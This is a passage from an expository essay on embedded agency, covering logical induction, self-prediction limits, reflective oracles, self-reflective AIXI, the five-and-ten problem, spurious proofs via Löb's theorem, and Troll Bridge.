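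It is also unclear which thoughts an agent should have before choosing its policy. Suppose the predictor asks for 100 if 91 is composite, and pays 10,000 if 91 is prime and the agent would have paid. An agent that has not thought about 91 might have credence 0.5 that it is prime, and would value the policy of paying at 4,950. A moment later it could notice that 91 is 7 × 13. Most people would then refuse to pay and regard the policy as a hasty mistake. But the case where the digit of pi is odd has the same structure, and differs only in how much work it takes to find the answer.

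An updateless agent could answer that it should judge a policy by how it does over many similar bets. If the predictor picked a thousand digits without regard to whether they were odd, paying would bring in an average of about 4,950 per bet, while computing first would bring in nothing. This is a good argument for paying in that series, but it doesn't help when the agent must decide which bets are similar, or when the claim at stake is a one-off conjecture that doesn't clearly belong to any series.

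Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once. An agent that isn't logically omniscient must therefore decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other agents' programs will do, before becoming updateless. If it waits, it may learn of a rival's commitment and give in to it, but if it hurries, it binds itself to whatever it believed at the time. When Kokotajlo first came across the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he writes that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

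## Predicting one's own reasoning

The formula for the value of a computation includes a probability for each possible result. The chess player could value free thinking time at 58 only because he expected it to leave his credence at 0.7 with probability 0.4 and at 0.2 otherwise. To value a line of thought, an agent must therefore predict something about its own reasoning. Such predictions have strict limits, but these limits matter less than one might expect.

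### A program that contradicts its own prediction

Suppose a program must answer yes or no, and can first run a second program that predicts its answer. If it then gives the opposite of the predicted answer, any prediction it receives will be wrong.

This argument works only if the program gets the prediction before it answers. An observer who keeps her prediction to herself may be right every time. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) recalls that for years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and felt that anything was possible until he ordered. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

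Lloyd extends the argument to every possible "decider", meaning a program that takes a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no or runs forever. Number the deciders and the questions, and put the answers in an endless table that starts like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | runs forever |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** |

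Suppose some program could fill in any cell. We could then write a new decider that looks up the diagonal cell for each question and gives a different answer, starting with no, no, yes. If the diagonal cell is "runs forever", it answers yes. The new decider differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so it is not in the table. But the table contains every decider, so no program can fill in every cell. Alan Turing used the same argument in the 1930s to show that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop.

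### How long a prediction takes

Most real decisions have a deadline, so suppose each decider has *T* steps to answer and silence counts as no. A program can fill in any cell by running the decider until the deadline, but it can't always do so within *T* steps. If it could, the decider that contradicts the diagonal would also meet the deadline, so it would be in the table and would have to contradict itself. Any general method of predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than making them. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who developed this form of the argument in 1965, showed that a number of steps proportional to *T*² is enough for the prediction.

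The same holds for a decider that answers questions about itself. Lloyd concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself" and suggests that this is why people feel free even if their decisions are completely determined.

Lloyd also claims that predicting our decisions must, on average, take at least as much effort as making them. His proof shows only that every general method is too slow for some decider on some question. It doesn't show how common such cases are, so it doesn't establish a claim about the average. His wife predicted his order immediately. If a program runs for a million steps and then answers yes regardless of what it found, anyone who reads its last line can also predict the answer. He accepts that a predictor may do well if it can sometimes be wrong or admit that it doesn't know.

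### Predicting a conclusion and predicting its usefulness

An engineer must choose between two designs for a footbridge and currently favours the first. She could spend another day on calculations. Her records show that such a day has changed her choice in one case out of five, and that the new choice was better by 30 on average. The day is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, and she should do the calculations if she would lose less than 6 by doing so.

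She only needs a credence for each conclusion she might reach and an estimate of how much each would improve her choice, so she doesn't have to know which design she will favour tomorrow.

An agent may find it as hard to predict whether tomorrow's calculations will change her mind as to do the calculations. The limits on self-prediction rule out a method that is always right and always fast, but she can still have a sensible credence, such as one in five, that she will change her mind. In the same way, one in ten is a sensible credence that a remote digit of pi is 7.

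The engineer gets her credences from records of similar days. Someone thinking about an unusual problem has no such records, so they need another standard for judging credences about their own later credences. The standard must also cover claims whose truth depends on how strongly the person believes them, as with the program that contradicts its own prediction. Logical induction provides a standard for both.

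### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, so a price of 0.4 represents a credence of 0.4. Prices can change every day. The market has two other parts:

- A deductive process publishes more and more proved sentences. For example, on day *n* it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
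- Traders are programs that use the day's number and the prices so far to place orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

A trader's holdings have a value in each possible world, where a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. On any day, the only worlds that count are those the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

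Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever. A trader that buys one share every day risks a limited amount until the deductive process publishes the theorem, and gains 0.5 every day afterwards, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof, a trader that buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3 spends 5 and holds shares worth at least 10.

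This standard is weaker than the requirement to avoid every Dutch book. A trader with a remote digit of pi stored in its program can take some money from a logical inductor, but only a limited amount, because the price eventually approaches the truth. The standard rules out only unlimited profits, which a trader could make if the market kept missing a pattern.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

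Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm has four main steps.

1. It generates a list of all efficient traders, by pairing every program with every suitable time limit and cancelling the orders of any program that exceeds its limit. On day *n*, it considers the first *n* traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than a copy's budget.
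3. It combines all the copies into one large trading firm. Traders further down the list and copies with larger budgets get less weight, so the firm can never lose more than 2 in total. If any trader exploits the market, the firm does too.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most $2^{-n}$ in any world. These gains add up to at most 1 over all the days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

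The last step works even though the firm's orders and the prices depend on each other, because the rules require orders to change continuously with prices. If the firm would buy a share at 0.3 and sell it at 0.6, it would do neither at some price in between. If it would buy at any price, the algorithm sets the price close to 1, where a buyer can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once.

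### What a logical inductor learns about itself

A logical inductor learns patterns before the deductive process confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The process can only confirm each output by running the program, which takes longer each time. The inductor's credence on day *n* that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1 as *n* grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in these claims at low prices and holding them until the process confirms the claims. For digits of pi so remote that no efficient trader can predict them, the inductor's credence that a given digit is 7 approaches 0.1.

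Some sentences are about the inductor's own prices, such as "the price of A on day 1,000 is above 0.7". For any series of such sentences that an efficient program can write out, the inductor's credences about its current prices become accurate, except when a price is very close to the threshold in the sentence.

Suppose that each day has its own sentence, which is true exactly when its price that day is below 0.8. A share priced below 0.8 pays 1 and is too cheap, while a share priced at 0.8 or more pays nothing and is too expensive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks a person how confident she is in the claim "at ten tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80%". Becoming sure that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming sure that it is false would make it true.

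The inductor's prices for these sentences approach 0.8 so closely that traders can't tell whether a price is above or below it, because orders that change continuously cannot react fully to very small differences in price. To an efficient trader, each sentence looks 80% likely to be true. A buyer would gain 0.2 on 80% of days and lose 0.8 on the other 20%, and so break even.

The diagonal argument implies that the inductor still can't predict with certainty whether each of these sentences is true. It assigns each one a credence that no efficient trader can improve on.

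### Trust in later credences

The inductor also learns about its future prices. Its current credence in a sentence approaches its current expectation of its later credence. If it expected the price to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later, and that buying would already have raised the price.

A second result concerns trust. Roughly, it is that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

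where φ is a sentence and the symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". If the inductor supposes that it will later have a credence above 0.95 in φ, its credence in φ on that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if φ looks unlikely now. This closely resembles total trust, and a related theorem extends it from sentences to bounded quantities, such as the payoff of an act.

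The inductor should not trust its later credences completely. Suppose φ is true exactly when the inductor's later credence in φ is below 0.5. If that later credence is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor's present credence in φ, given that later credence, should be 0. The exact theorem avoids this problem with a soft threshold, which gives only partial weight to later credences just above *p*. The inductor can then trust its later credences in general while expecting them to be wrong about paradoxical sentences.

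These results are enough for an approximate version of Good's theorem that covers thinking. Suppose a safe act is worth 50, and a risky act is worth 100 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. An agent that uses a logical inductor can choose now, or think for free and choose later.

1. The agent trusts its later estimates of payoffs, so it values waiting at about the average of what its later self will expect to get. Its later self will expect the larger of 50 and 100 times its later credence in φ.
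2. That average is at least 50, and at least 100 times the later credence that the agent now expects.
3. The later credence that it now expects is about equal to its present credence. Waiting is therefore worth at least about as much as the better of the two acts now.

The agent has credences in sentences about its later credences, so it can also estimate how much it would gain from thinking. A logical inductor could therefore supply figures like those the chess player used.

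### What logical induction does not provide

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. Someone could replace every price on day 23 with 0, and the market would still count as a logical inductor, because errors on finitely many days don't let a trader make unlimited profits. An agent that has to make an important decision on day 23 therefore has no guarantee about the credences it will use.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin of error, and give a deadline from which the inductor's credence stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence has a proof. If a sentence has no proof, the inductor's credence in it stays some distance below 1, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin at some point after the deadline. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable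 by searching for a proof while checking whether the credence is ever outside a margin after the deadline for that margin. No program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic.

The inductor also doesn't choose the order in which the deductive process outputs theorems. The bettor on pi wants to know one digit, but a logical inductor can't make the deductive process settle that digit next. It can estimate the value of waiting, but the theory doesn't cover choosing between two calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues list many conditions that good reasoning might meet, including that an agent should be able to concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision and compute only as much as the decision requires. They trace this condition to Savage's 1967 paper and acknowledge that their algorithm does not meet it.

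The algorithm is also extremely slow. To find prices, it must check them against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades, and 50 sentences have about a thousand trillion combinations. Logical induction is therefore a standard for reasonable credences about one's own thinking rather than a practical way to get them.

### Practising on logic

Abram Demski and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagree about whether a theory of agents needs logic. Demski points out that although agents ultimately want reward, they learn by predicting what they will observe, because prediction gives them plenty of feedback on how well they understand the world. He thinks reasoning about logic could help in the same way. An agent could test its methods on calculations it can finish, then apply the best ones to calculations it can't. For example, someone who has just learned the rules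 of chess can improve by working through possible games in her head before she plays anyone.

Kosoy accepts that prediction helps agents get reward but is not convinced that logic does. She prefers to start with a performance guarantee, such as a limit on how much reward an agent loses compared with the best strategy, and then look for agents that meet it. She doubts that proving theorems about programs would add anything useful to running them.

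Kosoy proposes an agent connected to a computer that can run any program for a limited time. The agent decides which programs to run and when, whereas a logical inductor cannot choose its own calculations. Suppose the weather follows a short program that takes ten hours to run, and a program with much more code gives the same results in a minute. The agent can learn from a few days of weather that the short program is right, because simple hypotheses need less evidence, but that program runs too slowly for its forecasts to be useful. Learning the fast program from the weather alone would take far more days. Instead, the agent can run both programs when it has nothing else to do, learn that they agree, and use the fast one. Kosoy calls the idea half-baked and has not worked out the guarantees.

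Demski agrees that this captures part of what he wants. He and Kosoy still disagree mainly about how an agent finds useful practice problems. Kosoy would study agents that face a series of similar problems and learn from them. Demski thinks the agent should have to work out for itself which imagined problems resemble its own, because a designer who supplies the series has already done much of the reasoning. The updateless agent had the same difficulty in deciding which bets were similar to the one on pi.

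### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Another approach is to ignore the limits on computing and study only how an agent could include itself in its model of the world. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles for this purpose in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?", and the machine may consult the oracle too. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

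The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks a reflective oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the machine would always output 0, and wrong if it always answered no, because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A logical inductor handles paradoxical sentences in much the same way, by staying uncertain at the threshold. But no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle.

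AIXI's actions are uncomputable, so a version that tried to predict its own actions would have no hypothesis that describes them. Reflective oracles solve this problem. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes self-reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent is itself such a machine, so it can learn to predict its own actions.

### A robot that doubts itself

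Self-reflective AIXI chooses only its next action and predicts its later actions the same way it predicts its environment. Ordinary AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action. The difference matters when something interferes with the agent.

Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. To illustrate with numbers, suppose cleaning such a room is worth 10, but on 60% of visits the robot malfunctions and does damage worth −20. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back because each time it plans to behave properly and expects 10. An agent that predicts its own actions learns how often it malfunctions in these rooms, values a visit at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, and stays out.

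The same caution can stop an agent from doing something it could easily do. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent's credence that it would sink is above 1/11, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, it has a false belief that it could correct only through an experiment that seems too dangerous to try, but here the belief is about itself.

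An agent that plans its whole route in advance would jump in and swim across, because it assumes it will follow the plan. But it would also keep returning to the radioactive room. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

Researchers have not yet shown that a self-predicting agent does as well as AIXI when nothing interferes with it. An earlier paper argued that Self-AIXI, an agent with separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment, does as well under a condition called "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth objects that this condition practically assumes the conclusion, because it amounts to the agent already knowing that it would swim. He proposed a clearer condition, that the agent be almost certain of the true environment and of its own actual policy. He has since marked his proof as broken, because the agent can still underestimate actions it doesn't take, and he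 doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Predicting one's own actions may be more useful among similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, studies agents that are uncertain about their own actions and learn to predict them as they learn to predict everything else. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about what others running similar programs will do, which allows forms of cooperation that agents like AIXI cannot achieve. Wyeth expects a similar effect when self-reflective AIXI plays against copies of itself, but he has not worked it out.

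### Why unlimited agents say little about limited ones

Self-reflective AIXI can be uncertain about its own future actions, such as whether it will swim, but it never lacks the time to work out a sum. AIXI has no use for a calculator or a notepad, and never has to decide what to think about. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address reasoning with limited resources. He once tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a more limited reasoner, but concluded that so much computing power leaves nothing interesting to study.

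He therefore asks how an agent with unlimited computing power should act when it is part of its world, which he hopes is an easier question. It may not have a clear answer, because an agent inside a world with limited computing power must itself be limited. One could instead imagine the computing power of both the agent and the world growing without limit, but the answer might depend on how much faster one grows than the other.

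Wyeth thinks that studying approximations to AIXI may still tell us something about limited reasoners. A complete theory of limited reasoners would have to identify something like the best program for a given machine, which is what bounded optimality requires. He considers this a lot to ask of a theory, since even an approximate answer would seem to solve the practical problem of building AI.

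## Choosing when one's own choice is among the facts

The engineer choosing a footbridge had a credence of one in five that another day of calculations would change her mind, and she used that credence to decide whether to do the calculations. An agent might also have a credence about the choice it is currently making. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense. For programs that reason about their own code, having such a credence can lead to mistakes that further thinking doesn't correct.

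### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Ana is deciding between red and white wine. While she is still making up her mind, can she have a credence of 0.7 that she will order red? The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such credences are useless to someone deliberating, and he helped persuade Isaac Levi that a deliberator should not have them. Their view is known as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

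In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak and a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain which one she will choose. The strong thesis is that she should not assign any probabilities to her options. He argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose Ana prefers red, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she orders it.

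1. Ana controls both the order and the purchase, so buying the ticket and ordering red is one of her options.
2. At any price below 10, this is better than ordering red without the ticket. Even at 9.99, she gains 0.01.
3. Her fair price for the ticket is therefore 10. If fair prices measure credences, she is certain that she will order red.
4. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer one of her options.
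5. The same reasoning applies to every choice. The only options left are those that a rational agent would choose, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz had objected that if Ana has any doubt that she will order red, she may be wary of paying 9.99 for the ticket. Levi replies that if she doubts it, she isn't treating the order as under her control, and is therefore predicting rather than deliberating.

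Step 3 is the weak point. Ana can make the ticket pay, so she will buy it whatever she expected to order, and the price she will pay reflects her control rather than her credence. Levi accepts that his conclusion depends on equating price with credence. He also accepts that she could have credences about her options, but thinks they would play no part in her deliberation. Sometimes they do, as with the player who had to guess which box a demon had left empty. He needed a credence about his own choice to work out where the money probably was.

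Alan Hájek argues against the thesis more broadly in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). If the thesis were true, Ana's credence that she will order red would vanish when she started deliberating and return when she had decided, although neither change would be a response to evidence. Other credences would vanish too. For example, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, could not have a credence about whether she will worry. Hájek also imagines someone who studies an unnamed agent, forms a credence about what that agent will choose, and then finds out that she is the agent. It would be odd if learning this made her credence disappear.

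Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now considering new evidence. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, but she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price regard deliberation as a similar kind of updating. They admit that one could also say she keeps her old credence until she replaces it, and they think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence. I. J. Good's dynamic probabilities support a description without gaps, since a chess player whose time runs out can act on whatever credence he has reached.

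In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about how a deliberating agent uses predictions. On this version, it is not rational for the agent to take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. Ana can then have a credence of 0.7 that she will order red, as long as she doesn't treat that credence as a reason to order red. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the weaker thesis that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random.

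Vavova's version is the most relevant to programs that reason about themselves. Such programs go wrong when they use a conclusion about their own choice as a premise in making that choice.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and wants as much money as possible. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2026, gives an informal version of how the agent can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the 5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it infers that 5 is more than 10, and takes the 5.

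The same trouble arises if the agent values each act by its expected utility conditional on taking that act. To value the 10, it needs the probability of receiving 10 given that it takes the 10:

$$P(\text{gets } 10 \mid \text{takes } 10) = \frac{P(\text{gets } 10 \text{ and takes } 10)}{P(\text{takes } 10)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it takes the 5, this is 0/0, which is undefined. A coherent agent that knows its own program would be certain of its choice, because the choice follows logically from the program. The laws of probability then allow the agent to value the 10 at 0. If it does, it takes the 5, as it was certain it would.

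If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will choose, the value of each option is defined but may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent thinks it would take the 10 only if it were damaged like this, and that it would lose 20 in other ways because of the damage. It then values taking the 10 at 10 − 20 = −10, and takes the 5. Its estimate is correct if it is damaged, but it has no estimate for taking the 10 undamaged, because it expects that never to happen.

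People reason in similar ways without harm. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might think she would have to be blind to take the 5. This is a strange way to think about taking the 5, but it doesn't matter because she takes the 10 anyway. The agent's prediction is equally strange, but it is about taking the 10, which is the better act.

### A valid proof that the ten is worthless

One might expect an agent that relies only on proofs to avoid such mistakes. It does not, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "P is provable" in some formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

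$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove this implication for every sentence. But if it could prove the implication for "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove the implication only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

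*Embedded Agency* applies the theorem to an agent that knows its own source code and the program of its world. The agent can take 5 or 10, and its payoff is the sum it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 leads to one payoff, taking the 10 leads to another, and the first payoff is higher. If it finds one, it takes the 5. If it finds none after a long search, it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

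1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof that favours the 5, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. These steps use only the two programs and ordinary logic, so the agent's formal system can prove the conclusion in step 5.
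7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

This is a spurious proof. Each step is valid and P is true, but P doesn't help the agent choose. The agent needs to know what it would get if it took the 10, but "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true only because it doesn't take the 10.

Searching for longer lowers the agent's payoff, even if the search itself carries no penalty. An agent that gives up before reaching the spurious proof takes the 10 by default, while one that searches for long enough always takes the 5. Limiting the search doesn't reliably solve the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so this kind of self-reference doesn't require unlimited proofs.

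This agent is somewhat contrived, because it takes the 10 only if its search fails. A fairer design searches for proofs about both acts, starting with the shortest, and then takes the act with the higher proven payoff. In the simple five-and-ten world it takes the 10, because the honest proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can fail. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out the 10, an honest proof has to follow that calculation. A spurious proof doesn't have to, because it concerns a part of the world's program that never runs, so it may be much shorter. The same article describes an agent that checks every proof it receives and still picks the worse act, because the spurious proof is valid.

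### Trying every act

Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and gets its estimates from a logical inductor, the market of credences described earlier. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and that the agent will get 0 if it takes the 10. The agent takes the 5, so the first bet is accurate and the second is void because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round, so the agent may take the 5 forever.

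The usual proposal is forced exploration, in which the agent takes each act with at least some small probability. It then sometimes takes the 10 and receives 10, and the trader loses money on its second bet. The agent eventually takes the 10 in almost every round. The gambler in the slot-machine example explored only when it expected the information to be worth more than it gave up. This agent has to explore even when it expects no such gain, because otherwise its estimates for acts it never takes would go untested.

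The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. To prevent this, *Embedded Agency* suggests that if the agent becomes too sure it will take one act, it should take another.

In the five-and-ten problem, taking the 5 in 1% of rounds to explore lowers the average payoff by only 0.05. But if one of the options is ruinous, an agent that takes it with a probability of 1% in each of 500 decisions has a more than 99% chance of ruining itself.

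Exploration also has a deeper fault. The agent can take the 10 because it looks best or because its program made it explore, and the consequences may differ, especially if someone else is trying to predict the agent. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a security guard whose employer is an excellent judge of character. The guard might profit from a single random theft, because the employer could not foresee it, but a guard who steals whenever it seems worthwhile would never get the job.

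*Two Major Obstacles* describes a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent also receives a large reward for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor knows as much as the agent does, so it can't foresee exploration. Suppose the reward is 100 times the probability that the predictor gives to the 5, and the agent departs from its usual action in 1% of rounds.

| Agent's usual act | Payoff in a round when it takes the 5 | Payoff in a round when it takes the 10 |
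|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | 104 | 109 |
| Take the 10 | 6 | 11 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it finds that taking the 10 brings 5 more, so it learns to take the 10 and gets about 11 per round instead of 104. Its data accurately show the effect of taking the 10 when nobody expects it, but the agent needed to know the effect of being an agent that normally takes the 10. Even a causal decision theorist can recognise this as a loss, because the agent's choices affect what the predictor expects in later rounds.

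The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the opponent is trying to imitate the agent, a random defection benefits the agent because the opponent doesn't predict it. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, a problem that Abram Demski presented using results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll under the bridge will destroy the bridge, which is worth −10. Which reasons are bad depends on the version of the problem.

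Suppose first that the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that learns only from experience, and starts out believing that crossing is slightly worse than staying, will cross only when it explores. It gets −10 each time, so its estimate of the value of crossing falls and it never crosses by choice. If it had started out believing that crossing was slightly better, it would have crossed by choice, received 10, and kept crossing. The pessimistic agent is right about exploratory crossings but wrong about deliberate ones, which it never observes.

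This failure depends on the agent's starting estimate, but an agent that relies on proofs will never cross, whatever its estimate. Suppose the agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields more than 0, and the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that B is provable, and that the agent crosses.
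2. Since it crosses, it must also have found a proof that crossing brings more than 0. Together, this proof and the proof of B imply that it doesn't cross.
3. But the system can also prove that the agent crosses, by following the agent's program step by step. The system is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if B is provable, B is true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove B.

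If the agent's formal system is consistent, the agent has no proof that crossing is worthwhile, so it stays. Staying isn't obviously a mistake for this agent. The bridge is safe only if the system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proof should not cross. Strangely, though, the agent also proves that crossing would end in disaster, as though stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

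An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, since it can take a calculated risk and cross. Suppose its credences agree with any proof it finds, and it takes the act with the higher expected utility except when it explores. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses to explore, or if the agent's logic is inconsistent.

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10.
2. It then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. If its logic is consistent, it will cross only to explore.
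3. If it crosses, it is therefore either exploring or using inconsistent logic. The troll destroys the bridge in both cases, so crossing does bring −10.
4. A proof that crossing brings −10 would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

The agent finds the proof and never crosses by choice. This looks like a mistake. If the agent were 99% sure that its logic was sound, a deliberate crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The agent refuses to cross even if the loss from a destroyed bridge is only a millionth of a unit, so its refusal comes from certainty about the bad outcome rather than caution. The proof that makes it certain works only because the agent would act on it. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each deliberate crossing, until it finds the proof and stops.

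An observer who knew the agent's program and saw it crossing would be right to expect an explosion. This is one defence of the agent, but the observer is explaining an act that the agent still has to choose. A chess player who sees that sacrificing his queen leads to checkmate in four moves should not keep his queen on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. He may doubt his skill because of earlier blunders, but he can't count the sacrifice itself as evidence of poor skill before he has worked out whether it is a good move.

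### Repairs and their prices

Vladimir Nesov proposed one repair for spurious proofs, known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some act and, if it finds one, takes that act immediately. If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the act would make the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore can't dismiss the 10 by first proving that it won't take the 10.

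*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that an agent's choice can depend on the order in which it looks for proofs. The agent knows its own search order and can find out whether any sentence is provable. For each act, it checks possible payoffs one at a time and records the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list for that act. If it checks 5 first for taking the 5, and 0 first for taking the 10, it takes the 5.

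If the agent checks the highest possible payoff first for every act, it takes the 10. If it could prove that it won't take an act, it could also prove that the act brings the highest payoff, since anything follows from a false premise. This search order therefore has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, no other order guarantees the best act in every problem with the same acts and possible payoffs.

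The drawback of this rule is that the agent deliberately stays ignorant of its own choice. Benson-Tilsen calls this unsatisfying and notes that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule. For an agent with probabilities, the natural equivalent is to take any act whose probability is 0, but this may leave the act with only an infinitesimal probability. A troll can also exploit the rule by destroying the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of it. The proof about exploration then works the same way, and the agent does not cross. But dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs in much simpler problems.

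A less artificial idea is to rely on the uncertainty an agent has before it finishes thinking. Ana doesn't know which wine she will order because she might still think of a good reason for either, so she doesn't need to order at random now and then to keep both options open. But nobody has turned this into a working rule. Her uncertainty shrinks as she approaches a decision, and the five-and-ten agent that feared cosmic rays shows that an agent can be uncertain whether it will take an action and still misjudge the action's value.

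An agent can block the Troll Bridge argument by giving less than full credence to what it proves. But anyone who trusts the proofs can then win money from the agent by betting on them. Correcting its credences to prevent this would again make it refuse to cross, which is a worse choice.

Löb's theorem also obstructs agents that must prove their future actions will meet some standard. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. In Troll Bridge, however, an agent that uses probabilities still fails if it accepts every proof it finds.

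Another repair is to give the agent counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if it acted differently) that come from outside its own reasoning. A designer can treat the world as a program with a gap where the agent goes, fill the gap with a program that takes the 10, and see that it gets 10. This avoids spurious proofs because the designer never has to suppose that a fixed program does something it doesn't do.

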